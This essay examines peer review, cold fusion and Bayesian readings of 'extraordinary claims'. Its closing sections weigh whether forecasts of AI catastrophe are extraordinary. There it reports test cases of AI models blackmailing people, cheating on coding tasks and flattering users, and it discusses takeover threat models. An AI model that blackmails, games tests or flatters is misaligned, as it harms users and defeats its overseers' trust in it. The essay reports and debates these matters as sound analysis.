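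Messinger and colleagues cite an early report from 2025 as a sign that the programme has improved the quality of such measurements. They don't claim that it has produced a reference experiment, only that programmes like it might still do so. The European Union has also funded two projects, worth nearly €10 million together. One led to a 2025 paper on signs of a previously unknown outcome when deuterium nuclei fuse at very low energies. If that result holds up, it would be interesting nuclear physics, but it would fall far short of showing that a cell can heat water.

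In August 2025 Berlinguette's group reported in *Nature* that it had produced fusion by firing deuterium ions from a plasma into palladium, and that loading the metal with more deuterium by electrolysis had raised the fusion rate by about 15 percent. The added deuterium gave the incoming ions more nuclei to hit. Of the later results, this one sounds most like a vindication of the Utah claim because it also involved palladium, deuterium and electrolysis, but the fusion happened because the ions were fast enough to get through the Coulomb barrier. Physicists have produced fusion by accelerating deuterium into solid targets for decades. As the 1989 panel explained, fusion in this form cannot yield useful power because most of the ions slow down in the metal before they fuse.

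Fleischmann and Pons had no beam and claimed that electrolysis alone caused fusion. To do that, electrolysis would have had to raise the natural rate by at least 40 powers of ten. Berlinguette's group found that electrolysis added 15 percent to a reaction already under way. They detected that reaction by its neutrons, which were almost entirely missing in 1989, and their apparatus used far more energy than the fusion released.

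## The norm against publicity before review

Referees had accepted Fleischmann and Pons's paper before the press conference, yet the announcement became the standard example of what happens when scientists bypass peer review. The mismatch arises because the norm combines four demands, and people who invoke it seldom say which one they mean:

- experts first: specialists see the work before the press does
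- disclosure: the authors publish their evidence fully enough for others to check it
- refereeing: independent specialists approve the paper for a journal
- replication: other researchers get the same result

An argument about AI risk posted on a forum can meet some of these demands but not others, so it matters which ones the University of Utah failed to meet.

Showing work to experts first protects legislators, investors and newspaper readers, who cannot judge a technical claim for themselves. Disclosure lets critics examine the work. A few referees screen it before publication, usually in private. Only replication tests whether the result is true, and almost no field requires it before publication, because other laboratories usually learn of a result by reading the paper.

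The Utah team announced its cold fusion result to the press before presenting it to other experts. It also disclosed too little about the experiment, and researchers at Caltech spent weeks guessing at the details. Referees did review the paper, but hastily. Nobody had replicated the result, which is true of most new findings, but the Utah team, unlike most discoverers, asked Congress for millions of dollars within five weeks.

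The gamma-ray evidence suggests that poor disclosure did more harm than poor refereeing. The journal's referees approved a faulty spectrum, but once it was public, physicists at MIT could show what was wrong with it. The paper gave only final figures for the heat, which left critics much less to examine, and people still argue about the heat.

### Rules older than cold fusion

Robert Merton, an American sociologist, described the ideal behind the norm in 1942. Under organised scepticism, one of his four norms of science, researchers should suspend judgement until the evidence is in and examine every claim by the same logical and empirical standards. Under another, which he called communism, findings are the common property of scientists and secrecy is a breach. Both norms support disclosure and replication. Neither requires journals to use referees, though later writers tied them to refereeing.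 *How peer-review constrains cognition* describes an idealised model in which manuscripts go into a journal, decisions come out, and science accumulates secure knowledge in keeping with Merton's norms.

The rules against early publicity came from journal editors. In 1960 Samuel Goudsmit, who edited *Physical Review Letters*, warned physicists that he might reject papers whose main contents had already appeared in the daily press. In 1969 Franz Ingelfinger, editor of the *New England Journal of Medicine*, adopted a similar policy, which became known as the Ingelfinger rule. He would not publish research that its authors had already released elsewhere, including to the news media. His motives were partly commercial, because medical newspapers were printing findings before his journal could. Later editors defended the rule mainly as a way to keep unreviewed medical claims from the public, and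 made exceptions for talks at scientific meetings and for urgent threats to health.

The complaint about science by press conference, meaning the announcement of a result to the news media before other scientists can examine the evidence, also dates from before Utah. In March 1980 the same journal printed a letter, "Gene Cloning by Press Conference", from Spyros Andreopoulos, a public affairs officer at Stanford's medical school. He objected that new biotechnology companies such as Biogen and Genentech were using scientific news to attract attention and money, not that their results were false. That January Biogen had told reporters that its scientists had made bacteria produce human interferon, a protein that many people hoped would treat cancer. The result was sound, and a paper in *Nature* followed within months. Genentech's human insulin, announced at a press conference in 1978, was also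 real and went on sale in the early 1980s. In 1989 the University of Utah, which had patents to protect, used scientific news in much the same way.

### How refereeing became a mark of science

Many scientists assume that refereeing is as old as scientific journals. Baldwin (2020), in *Peer Review*, traces this belief to a 1971 article by Merton and Harriet Zuckerman. They credited the practice to Henry Oldenburg, who founded the Royal Society's *Philosophical Transactions* in 1665. Historians who re-examined the evidence found that Oldenburg printed more or less what he liked.

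Written referees' reports began at the Royal Society in the 1830s, after William Whewell suggested that two Fellows should report on each paper. He wanted the Society to publish the reports to start a debate. Whewell and his fellow referee could not agree on what to write in the first report, and the reports soon became confidential advice. They were meant to spare the Society embarrassment, and referees did not have to decide whether a finding was true. Commercial journals such as *Nature* mostly let their editors choose which papers to publish, and this did not hurt the journals' reputations.

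Even some leading physicists were unfamiliar with refereeing well into the twentieth century. *In referees we trust?* (Baldwin 2017) describes how the editor of *Physical Review* sent Albert Einstein a critical report in 1936 on his paper arguing that gravitational waves do not exist. Einstein replied that he had not authorised anyone to show the manuscript to specialists before it was printed, and took it elsewhere. His surprise was reasonable, because the journal had published his paper with Podolsky and Rosen the year before without consulting a referee. *Physical Review* did not require every paper to be refereed until the 1960s. According to *Biomedical publishing*, *Science* and the *Journal of the American Medical Association* did not use referees routinely until after the 1950s. *From mouthpiece of an emerging specialty to voice for high-quality research*, a history of an anaesthesia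 journal, dates routine refereeing to 1973 at *Nature* and 1976 at *The Lancet*.

Part of the reason was that editors could no longer judge the growing number of specialised papers alone. But this does not explain why scientists came to see refereeing as essential to good science, which Baldwin attributes to American politics. In the mid-1970s, members of Congress attacked the National Science Foundation for funding research they considered frivolous, and one of them, John Conlan, called its review of proposals a sham. At hearings in July 1975, nearly every witness defended review by fellow scientists as a crucial part of science. Such review offered a compromise in which scientists accounted for public money but only other scientists judged their work. The term "peer review" spread in the same years. Journals in other countries followed later, partly because they wanted American authors.

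By this account, refereeing had been a widely accepted test of scientific legitimacy for less than twenty years when Fleischmann and Pons made their announcement, and some people still did not accept it. *The Lancet*'s editors complained in 1989 that in the United States "far too much is being asked of peer review", and said their own reviewers were only advisers.

*Nature*, which had refereed systematically for sixteen years, presented cold fusion that spring as a contest between reviewed and unreviewed work. It printed Steven Jones's paper after review and told readers that Fleischmann and Pons had not answered its referees. According to the *London Review of Books*, they submitted their work to *Nature* on 24 March, the day after the press conference. *Nature* also reported, wrongly, that the two chemists had said at the press conference that their formal paper was going to *Nature*. Readers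 would have thought that no referee had yet approved the work, although another journal had already accepted it.

*Nature*'s editor, John Maddox, apologised for the mistake in July, in *End of cold fusion in sight* (1989). But he called the conventional advice, to send the work to a respectable journal and trust its referees, "too bland", and asked why people who believed they could change the world should not say so in their own way. The main danger, he thought, was that they might be mistaken. Colleagues would ordinarily have warned the researchers of pitfalls, but five years of secrecy had kept potential sceptics away. He added that it would still be interesting to see the researchers' data. His criticisms therefore concern the failure to consult experts first and to disclose data far more than the lack of refereeing, although people still cite the affair mostly as a lesson about peer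 review.

### What 1989 added

A Skepticblog post (2012) says cold fusion is largely why scientists now expect a peer-reviewed paper soon after a startling announcement. The claim is plausible but hard to prove, because there are other possible causes. Goudsmit and Ingelfinger had set similar rules before cold fusion, and from 1991 physicists could post papers on a public server, which made it much easier to release the evidence along with the news.

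The Utah announcement did change what a breach of the norm implied. Biogen's press conference had offended people but gave them little reason to doubt the interferon. After 1989 scientists had a famous case in which the publicity was improper and the result also failed, so they could treat a press conference without a paper as evidence that something was wrong with the science. The physicist David Goodstein called the episode "science by press conference and E-mail" in an essay that Messinger and colleagues quote at length.

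They also quote Nathan Lewis, the Caltech chemist who had led the attack in Baltimore. At a workshop in October 1989, Lewis warned against citing confirmations from laboratories whose results had not been "discussed in scientific meetings or written up in peer-reviewed journals". A talk to specialists met this standard. Requiring journal review would have ruled out the results his own group presented in Baltimore, which no journal had reviewed at the time.

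### The norm in other cases

In practice, a case often meets some of the four demands but not others. The table compares the Utah case with seven others. Among the experimental claims, only Benveniste's came with reported replications, and his co-authors performed them.

| Case | Experts before press | Evidence open to checking | Refereed when announced | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benveniste's water memory, 1988 | referees only | after an inspection | yes | failed blind tests |
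| Fleischmann and Pons, 1989 | no | very little | yes | not confirmed |
| Jones's neutrons, 1989 | partly | largely | not until April | not confirmed |
| Perelman's proofs, 2002–03 | yes | yes | no | correct |
| Arsenic life, 2010 | referees only | largely | yes | retracted in 2025 |
| OPERA's neutrinos, 2011 | barely | largely | no | equipment fault |
| BICEP2's gravitational waves, 2014 | barely | largely | no | dust |
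| OpenAI's manuscripts, 2026 | no | yes | no | three of 722 withdrawn |

Jones's paper is the closest comparison with Utah, because it appeared in the same weeks and also claimed fusion in metal. It passed *Nature*'s referees, but the neutrons it reported held up no better than Utah's heat. In July *Nature* printed a Yale group's failed replication, which Maddox called another nail in the coffin of cold fusion. Jones kept more of his reputation, probably in part because he claimed much less. Refereeing may also have helped his reputation, but it did not make his result more reliable.

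The case of Jacques Benveniste, a French immunologist, had already shown in 1988 how little a refereed paper can mean. He reported that white blood cells responded to an antibody diluted so much that probably no molecule of it remained. *Nature*'s referees could not find the error. Maddox asked for replications, and laboratories in Israel, Italy and Canada supplied them, but their scientists were also co-authors. He then published the paper with a note of editorial reservation. *A Brief History Of Dubious Science* points out that *Nature* had twice before printed doubtful papers with editorials questioning them. Maddox had also made publication conditional on an inspection of the laboratory, which he visited with the magician James Randi and Walter Stewart, an investigator of scientific fraud. The effect disappeared when the experimenters did not know which tubes held the diluted antibody.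 On paper, Benveniste had met every demand except convincing experts first, but the replications were not independent and the original counts were not properly blind.

The arsenic-life paper followed the rules on publicity almost perfectly. In December 2010 *Science* published a refereed report that a bacterium from Mono Lake in California could build arsenic into its DNA in place of phosphorus, and NASA held its press conference the same day. Within days Rosemary Redfield, a microbiologist at the University of British Columbia, argued on her blog that the authors had not purified the DNA well enough and that the bacteria could have lived on traces of phosphorus. A NASA spokesman replied that the agency considered it inappropriate to debate science through the media and bloggers. Here the norm against unreviewed claims gave NASA a reason not to answer an objection that proved correct. In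 2012 two groups, one including Redfield, reported in *Science* that the bacterium needed phosphorus and that its DNA contained no meaningful amount of arsenic. *Science* retracted the paper in July 2025, without alleging misconduct and against the authors' wishes.

The physicists of the OPERA experiment announced their result before it was refereed, but they handled it more carefully than NASA did. In September 2011 they reported that neutrinos sent 730 kilometres from CERN, near Geneva, to a laboratory in central Italy had arrived about 60 billionths of a second earlier than light would have. They posted a paper, presented it at a seminar and asked other physicists to help find a mistake. A few months later they found a badly connected fibre-optic cable and a clock running at the wrong rate. In 2012 other detectors at the same laboratory measured neutrinos travelling at the speed of light,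 within the error of the measurement. The publicity still did harm. The collaboration's two leaders resigned after many members lost confidence in them, and newspapers spent months asking whether Einstein was wrong. But the physicists had described the result as an anomaly that needed checking, so few people committed money or careers to it.

The BICEP2 team, which ran a telescope at the South Pole, sounded much more certain. In March 2014 it announced signs of gravitational waves from the first instant of the universe and released its papers the same day. Dust in our galaxy can produce a similar pattern, and the team had based one of its dust estimates on a map taken from a slide in another group's talk. Outside physicists questioned this within weeks. In the version that passed review in June, the team conceded that dust might explain more of the signal. That made the published paper better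 than the one the press had seen, and referees and outside critics probably share the credit. By early 2015, a joint analysis with the group that had made the dust map had found no significant evidence of the waves.

Grigori Perelman's proof of the Poincaré conjecture is a clear case of sound work that no journal refereed. The conjecture, a problem about three-dimensional shapes, had been open since 1904. Perelman posted his proof online in three papers between November 2002 and July 2003 and never submitted them to a journal. Several teams of mathematicians spent about three years checking the arguments and writing out the missing steps, which is far more scrutiny than a journal's referees usually give. Perelman was offered a Fields Medal in 2006 and a million-dollar prize in 2010, and declined both.

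These cases are remembered because they were unusual, so they cannot show how reliable refereed papers are on average. But they suggest that disclosure affects how soon people find an error. Critics of BICEP2 and of the arsenic paper could identify specific weaknesses within weeks because they could read a full account of the work. Benveniste's error was found when outsiders visited his laboratory. The argument over the heat reported in Utah has lasted longest, and the account of that work was the least detailed.

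### Proofs that a computer can check

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts, written by an unreleased model, that solved or made progress on 372 problems. No journal had refereed them. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), the company withdrew three of them the next day because a sign error invalidated an argument in one and a construction used in the other two.

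The release treated the press and the experts alike, but it disclosed a great deal. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* lists estimates of the computing used, ten summaries of the model's reasoning and figures on how many problems it attempted, which show how selective the results are. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) puts the number of problems attempted at about 4,000, so the model made progress on roughly one in eleven. Fleischmann and Pons's paper gave no failure rate.

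About 45 percent of the manuscripts also came with code in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. None of the three withdrawn papers had any. OpenAI had released ten results in August, each with Lean code.

A reader with a suitable computer can repeat such a check without trusting the author, the company or a referee. This makes something close to replication easy for a proof, which it can't be for an experiment with a palladium electrode. But the computer only confirms that the proof establishes the statement in the code, and somebody still has to confirm that this statement is the theorem in the paper. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) illustrates the problem with a faulty version of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Lean's natural numbers include zero, so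 a version that doesn't exclude zero is false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts that statement as properly written, though it would reject any proof of it.

Such mismatches occur in practice. Xena found that, of 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, about 38 had code that did not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had never said it did. In one paper OpenAI claims a proof of Lech's conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but the code covers only a corollary. Comparing the paper's statement with the coded one is usually easy for a Lean expert and far less work than refereeing a long proof, but it can be laborious when the definitions are new. One coded statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, depends on more than 10,000 lines of code written for the purpose.

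Human authors can use the same method. In *Lean for the working mathematician*, Taylor (2026) explains how he verifies his own papers with the help of AI and how others can do the same. But specialists are wary of haste. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) warn that a badly run effort to formalize all of mathematics would at best waste resources and more likely do lasting damage.

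### What referees catch

Outside mathematics, few fields have anything like a mechanical check, so much depends on how well reviewers find errors. Several medical journals have tested their reviewers by planting errors in papers. In a study published in 2008, Sara Schroter and colleagues sent 607 reviewers for the *British Medical Journal* three papers, each with nine major errors. The reviewers found an average of between 2.6 and 3 errors per paper, and training made little difference. William Baxt and colleagues ran a similar test at the *Annals of Emergency Medicine* in 1998. About two thirds of the reviewers failed to notice that the paper's results did not support its conclusions.

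Journals normally use more than one referee, which catches more errors. If each referee independently finds 29 percent of the major errors, as in Schroter's first paper, two will find about half and three about 64 percent. The true figures are probably lower, because referees tend to notice the same obvious mistakes. The same arithmetic is also an argument for disclosure, since twenty careful readers would find nearly every error that is not unusually hard to spot. But a paper seldom gets that many careful readers unless its claim is famous. A routine paper may have no critical readers other than two referees before others rely on it.

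An author's reputation also influences referees. In an experiment by Jürgen Huber and colleagues, published in 2022, economists and other researchers reviewed the same finance paper but saw different author names. Of those who saw only the name of its Nobel prize-winning author, 23 percent recommended rejection, compared with 65 percent of those who saw only the name of his little-known co-author. Baldwin reports that a British parliamentary inquiry in 2011 found "little solid evidence" that peer review works, though it considered the practice crucial to the reputation of research.

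Comparisons of preprints with their published versions suggest that review changes most papers only modestly. Liam Brierley and colleagues (2022) examined biomedical preprints that journals had published by the end of April 2020. The conclusions in the abstract changed in 17 percent of papers on COVID-19 and 7 percent of papers on other subjects, and most of these changes did not alter the paper's main message. The study covered only preprints that journals accepted, so it cannot show how many bad ones referees rejected.

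Researchers judge preprints by more than whether they have been refereed. In a study published in 2020, Courtney Soderberg, Timothy Errington and Brian Nosek surveyed 3,759 researchers from many disciplines. The respondents gave high importance to links to data and materials and to independent checks of a preprint's claims, and less to the authors' identity or other readers' opinions. What people say in a survey may differ from what they do, as the Nobel prize experiment suggests, and few preprint servers at the time displayed the information that respondents wanted. Physicists have long read unreviewed papers routinely, but Baldwin notes that they may still regard a paper as somewhat questionable if it never appears in a journal.

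## What "extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence" means

Scientists who doubt an unreviewed claim often cite a second rule, that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. This rule is older than refereeing and concerns what a claim asserts, not how researchers released it. "Extraordinary" has several meanings, and not all of them are reasons to doubt a claim, though people tend to quote the rule as if its meaning were obvious.

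### From miracles to the paranormal

The saying began in arguments about religion. O'Toole (2021), in *Extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence*, traces it to Benjamin Bayly, who wrote in 1708 that very extraordinary matters need "a very extraordinary proof". Forty years later the Scottish philosopher David Hume gave a reason for it in *An Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding*. Someone who hears of a miracle can conclude either that it happened or that the witness is lying or mistaken. Hume rejected whichever would be the greater miracle, so testimony could establish a miracle only if its falsehood would be more miraculous than the event. He thought no testimony had ever met that standard.

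The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace put the same idea in terms of probability in the 1810s. Deming (2016), in *Do Extraordinary Claims Require Extraordinary Evidence?*, describes Laplace's example of an urn of a million balls, only one of them black. A witness reports the color of each ball drawn and is wrong one time in a thousand. Over a million draws, the black ball comes up about once, but the witness calls about a thousand white balls black. A report of the black ball is therefore almost certainly false, even though the witness is nearly always right.

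Daniel Loxton collected later examples in Skepticblog's *Wonderful Phenomena Demand Wonderful Evidence* (2012). In the nineteenth century, Christian writers used the saying against Quakers and Spiritualists, and also to defend their own miracles. The wording "Extraordinary claims demand extraordinary evidence" appears in a 1911 book in favour of spirit photography, whose author believed he was supplying that evidence.

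The American sociologist Marcello Truzzi revived the saying in 1975, in a letter to a parapsychology journal. He wrote that a witness who reports seeing two men shake hands needs less support than one who reports seeing two men float in the air, because believing the second would mean rebuilding our view of nature. Truzzi asked for extraordinary "proof". The astronomer Carl Sagan changed this to "evidence" in 1977 and made the saying famous two years later in his book *Broca's Brain*. Sagan's word is better because evidence comes in degrees and experiments never give complete proof. In the same book, he wrote that scientists should pursue the extraordinary and that their hostility to novelty was as much a problem as public gullibility, so he did not mean the rule as a reason to ignore strange claims.

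### The rule in numbers

Sagan never defined "extraordinary", but probability theory offers a definition. Secular Frontier's *Extraordinary Claims Require Extraordinary Evidence (ECREE), Part 1* (2012) defends the slogan on this basis, treating a probability as a person's degree of belief given what they already know. Bayes' rule, which takes its name from the English clergyman Thomas Bayes, then describes how new evidence should change the belief:

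posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds we give a claim before considering the new evidence, and the posterior odds are the odds we give it afterwards. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. An extraordinary claim is one with very low prior odds, and extraordinary evidence is evidence with a very high likelihood ratio.

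Suppose a claim has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being true, or odds of 1 to 9,999. It is tested with an experiment that always detects the effect if it is real and gives a false positive 5 percent of the time if it is not. A positive result then has a likelihood ratio of 20, which raises the odds to 20 to 9,999, or a probability of about 0.2 percent. The claim is now about twenty times as likely, but still almost certainly false.

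If a second laboratory gets the same result, and its errors are independent of the first laboratory's, the odds rise by another factor of 20, to 400 to 9,999, a probability of about 4 percent. Two more such results would make the claim very probable. But if the same measurement fault could explain both laboratories' results, the second result adds almost nothing.

Most real cases fall in between. The middle column below assumes that if an error misled the first laboratory, there is a 50% chance that the same error would mislead all the others.

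| Positive results | Errors independent | Even chance of a shared fault | Fault certainly shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| 2 | 4% | 0.4% | 0.2% |
| 3 | 44% | 0.4% | 0.2% |
| 4 | 94% | 0.4% | 0.2% |

If there is an even chance that the laboratories share a fault, the probability that the claim is true never rises above 0.4 percent, even if a hundred of them report success. Only a different method or a test for the fault itself can raise it further.

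Extraordinary evidence need not look impressive. The chance that a particular number wins a lottery may be one in ten million, yet people rightly believe a newspaper that reports that it won. Newspapers make mistakes, but if another number had won, a misprint would hardly ever have produced exactly this one, so the likelihood ratio is enormous.

### Counting the laboratories that found heat

Supporters of cold fusion often point to the number of laboratories that have reported excess heat. In 1989 the Department of Energy's panel counted five groups that had found it and thirteen that had not. We can combine these results using Bayes' rule if we assume error rates, and the figures that follow are only illustrations.

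This calculation treats each group as a single trial. It assumes that half of all groups would find heat if the effect were real, and that 5 percent would report it by mistake if it were not. Each positive report multiplies the odds by 10, and each failure roughly halves them. The five positive reports multiply the odds by 100,000 and the thirteen failures divide them by about 4,200, for a net factor of about 24. This is hardly more than the factor from the single experiment in the example above, and it would raise a claim that began at odds of 1 to 9,999 to a probability of only about 0.2 percent.

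If the effect is real but rare, the failures are weaker evidence against it. Each success is also weaker evidence, because a rare effect is not much more likely than a mistake to produce a positive report. If only 15 percent of groups would find heat, the net factor rises from 24 to 57, but the probability that the effect is real is still below 1 percent.

These calculations also treat the five groups' errors as independent, which favors the claim. Several of the groups used open cells, so they made the same assumption about the energy that leaves with the gas. If there was even a one-in-forty chance that a shared fault misled all five, the eighteen results together would count against the claim.

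The result depends heavily on the prior. A reader who started at 1 percent would finish at about 20 percent if there were no shared fault. The meaning of "extraordinary" matters when choosing the prior.

### Three senses of "extraordinary"

A claim may be extraordinary because it contradicts a well-tested theory, because nothing like it has happened before, or because its consequences would be very large. The cold fusion claim was extraordinary in all three ways, which makes the three easy to confuse.

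A conflict with well-tested theory lowers the prior most, since the claim can be true only if the theory is wrong or does not apply. But the prior is not as low as the theory's predictions might imply. Physicists calculated that fusion in palladium would have to be at least 40 powers of ten faster than expected. The odds against the claim were never that long, because the calculation might have left something out. The chance of that was small, but nobody could have put it as low as one in 10⁴⁰.

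Lack of precedent lowers a claim's prior less than contradicting experience does. Hume's example, which Skepticblog quotes, is a man from a hot country who hears that water turns solid in the cold. Hume thought the man should want fairly strong testimony, but he did not class ice with miracles. The man had seen water only in warm weather, so the report did not contradict his experience.

A claim's large consequences do not lower its prior probability. A rusty bolt is no less likely to break in a bridge that carries a motorway than in one that carries a footpath. An engineer may want more evidence before declaring the motorway bridge safe, because a mistake there would do more harm. The consequences therefore affect how sure someone should be before acting. They can also give people a motive to exaggerate, as the hope of patents may have done in Utah, but this makes their reports weaker evidence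 and does not change the prior.

Deming, of the University of Oklahoma, argues that scientists misuse the slogan by confusing these senses. His example is the hypothesis that a comet or asteroid set off a sudden cold period about 12,900 years ago. Its supporters had found glass spherules, iridium and signs of widespread fire in sediments of the right age, but two critics called the idea an extraordinary claim and warned that "spectacular stories" use up science's credibility. Deming objects that a surprising or unpopular hypothesis need not meet a special standard. In his view, a claim is extraordinary only if a huge number of observations show the exact opposite, as they do for the claim that a lump of lead will hang in the air when released. He says heat from a cold fusion cell would likewise be extraordinary only if many identical experiments had already failed to produce it, not just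 because nobody had produced it before.

He is right that novelty alone is a weak objection, but his requirement of identical experiments is too strict. No two experiments are identical, so by this standard almost nothing would count as extraordinary. Even the floating lead would not count if someone released it in a new place. People also learn from similar cases, and they use theories to judge which similarities matter. Nobody had run the Utah cell before 1984, but physicists had observed deuterium nuclei fusing many times and knew what the reaction produced.

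Deming's argument works better when applied separately to two claims that Fleischmann and Pons made together. Their claim that a palladium cell gives off unexplained heat was mainly unprecedented. Their claim that deuterium fusion produced the heat, with almost no neutrons, contradicted well-tested physics and needed much stronger evidence.

So8res (2016) points out in *Ordinary claims require ordinary evidence* that people can reject almost any unwelcome claim by demanding extraordinary evidence for it. Anyone who calls a claim extraordinary should therefore be able to explain why its prior probability is low.

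### Is a forecast of AI catastrophe extraordinary?

Human extinction caused by AI would have extraordinary consequences, but their scale does not affect the claim's prior probability. No technology has ever wiped out humanity, which is some evidence against the claim, but less than it first seems, because nobody could be alive to find human extinction in the historical record. The many technologies that people have made safe are more useful evidence, if advanced AI is similar enough to them.

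The claim that AI could cause a catastrophe does not contradict any well-tested theory, and here the comparison with cold fusion is weakest. Nuclear physics gave a definite rate for fusion in palladium, but no comparable law limits how capable a machine can become or guarantees that it will do what its makers intend. S.K., in *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*, argues that anyone who rejects the case for catastrophe must believe either that vastly superhuman AI is impossible or that it will be easy to align (to give the goals people want it to have). This leaves out other ways of avoiding disaster, such as deciding not to build it. Many things that no law forbids never happen, so the absence of a law is no reason to think a catastrophe likely, but it does mean that a very low prior needs a justification from outside physics.

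The sceptical argument can be set out in three steps:

1. The claim that advanced AI will cause a catastrophe has a low prior.
2. The evidence for the claim is weak.
3. People should therefore give it little credence.

The argument is valid by Bayes' rule, because low prior odds multiplied by a modest likelihood ratio are still low. Anyone who rejects the conclusion has to dispute a premise.

### Where a prior could come from

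The best-known attack on AI risk estimates is that nobody has a sound way to produce them. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University make this case in AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They consider three methods:

- **Past frequencies.** Insurers can estimate the risk of a car accident from thousands of earlier ones. Nothing in the past is similar enough to extinction by AI. Researchers have tried animal extinctions and the industrial revolution, but neither shows whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.
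- **Calculation from a theory.** Astronomers can estimate the risk from large asteroids because they know how the frequency of impacts falls with size. No such model exists for technical progress and politics.
- **Personal judgement.** Forecasters can simply give a number, but the numbers vary enormously. In a months-long tournament that began in 2022, the median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3 percent among AI experts and 0.38 percent among people with a strong forecasting record. A quarter of the experts said 12 percent or more.

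They argue that a good forecasting record on other questions does not help much, because it cannot show whether someone exaggerates very small risks. They imagine a forecaster who knows the true probability of every event but never gives a figure below 1 percent. Under one common scoring method, it would take around a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that this forecaster was worse than a perfect one. They also suspect that people who already worry about AI are more likely to take up AI safety or forecasting, which would push the estimates up.

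This is a strong objection to anyone who presents 10 percent as a measurement, but it does not support the first premise of the sceptical argument. If no method can show that the risk is 10 percent, none can show that it is one in a million. Aryeh Englander, a reader who commented on the essay, asked whether uncertainty applies in both directions. Narayanan and Kapoor also write that restrictions on AI development would probably increase the risk, which is itself a forecast.

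Narayanan and Kapoor offer a partial answer by arguing that the burden of evidence is unequal. People who want governments to restrict others' freedom must justify the estimates they rely on, while people who oppose the restrictions need not. This is a reasonable principle about the use of state power, but it has no bearing on how likely a catastrophe is. The philosophers Pigliucci and Boudry complain that in disputes over pseudoscience, both sides often invoke the burden of proof as a rhetorical move. They want to define it through Bayesian decision theory, which keeps the probability of a claim separate from the consequences of acting on it.

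In *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, Hickman (2024), who worked at the forecasting site Metaculus, defends putting numbers on risks even when nobody can measure them. She argues that words such as "negligible" are also forecasts, but vaguer, and that numbers make it easier to see where two people disagree. She imagines someone who puts the risk at one in a million but would raise it to one in a thousand after a huge AI-enabled cyberattack, which this person thinks has a 1 percent chance of happening. These figures are inconsistent, because a 1 percent chance of reaching one in a thousand already makes the risk at least one in 100,000, ten times the stated figure. Hickman does not mention this, but it supports her argument, because nobody could have found the inconsistency if the person had only said "very unlikely".

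Her other main example, forecasts of Russia's invasion of Ukraine, is less helpful because Narayanan and Kapoor already accept that forecasting works for events of that kind. Metaculus forecasters put the chance of an invasion at 34 percent in mid-December 2021 and at 70 percent two weeks before it happened.

Confidence in safety also needs an argument. Leonard Dung, a philosopher at Ruhr University Bochum, discusses a method that Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne devised to show this. Instead of asking what would have to go wrong, they list four ways in which humanity could survive:

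- AI stops improving before it becomes dangerous.
- Societies decide not to build dangerous AI.
- The most powerful systems have goals compatible with human survival.
- People can detect and disable the systems that do not.

A catastrophe happens only if all four safeguards fail, so its probability is the chance that the first fails, times the chance that the second fails given that the first has, and so on. If each of these chances is 50 percent, the risk is about 6 percent. To reduce it to one in a thousand, each safeguard would need to work about 82 percent of the time even after the earlier ones had failed, or at least one would have to be much more reliable than that.

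Dung points out that the method can overstate the risk because its list may leave out some ways to survive. For instance, many powerful AI systems might keep one another in check without any human control. He therefore treats the result as an upper limit. Arguments that describe particular routes to disaster miss other routes, so he treats their results as a lower limit and recommends using both. These limits are only as reliable as the guesses behind them, and Narayanan and Kapoor's objection applies to each guess. But the method shows that a very low estimate also depends on assumptions, and anyone who gives one should be able to say which safeguard they are relying on.

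### Whether the evidence can be tested

The second premise, that the evidence is weak, has more support. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) defend it in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, a reply to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Barnett and colleagues have a stake in the answer because they founded Mechanize, an AI company whose critics say its work will destroy the world. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that current training methods will give AI systems strange goals that nobody chose, and that systems powerful enough to pursue those goals will kill everyone as a side effect. Barnett and colleagues object that the book supports this with parables and an analogy to evolution, and that its theory makes no predictions about existing systems that could prove it wrong.

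Yudkowsky and Soares regard the mostly friendly behavior of today's chatbots as poor evidence of what the systems want, because companies train them to seem friendly. Barnett and colleagues reply that one could doubt a coworker who brings home-made biscuits to the office in the same way. The biscuits might be part of a plot to poison everyone, they argue, but nobody should take that idea seriously without specific evidence.

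By Bayes' rule, both sides are partly right. If a friendly AI and a dangerous one would behave the same way today, friendly behaviour has a likelihood ratio of one and leaves the odds unchanged. People trust the colleague with the biscuits because their prior comes from meeting thousands of such colleagues and no poisoners. Nobody has that kind of experience with superhuman AI, so the biscuit example shows how much the dispute depends on the prior but not what the prior should be.

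As evidence from existing systems, Yudkowsky and Soares list cases in which AI models blackmailed people in tests, cheated on coding tasks, and flattered users excessively or encouraged their delusions. They also cite the chatbot Grok calling itself "MechaHitler". Barnett and colleagues answer that these are all human failings, not signs of alien goals. S.K. replies that Grok's behaviour followed from one badly judged instruction by an employee, and that human failings would not be reassuring in a superhuman system. The incidents are reasonable evidence that training does not reliably produce the behaviour developers want. They are much weaker evidence that it will produce systems that kill everyone, because they would be unsurprising even if developers later fixed such problems.

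Supporters of the theory also cannot count only the evidence that favours it. If bad behaviour makes the theory more likely, good behaviour must make it at least slightly less likely. The two effects need not be equal, because a rare event can be strong evidence for the theory while its absence on any given day is only weak evidence against it.

One reader replied to the essay on the Effective Altruism Forum that the most dangerous behaviour may not appear until systems are very capable, and that logical arguments count as well as experiments. This is true, and a good argument can justify changing a prior. But the reader also concedes much of the complaint, because if the theory predicts no warning signs, nobody can confirm it by observation before the disaster.

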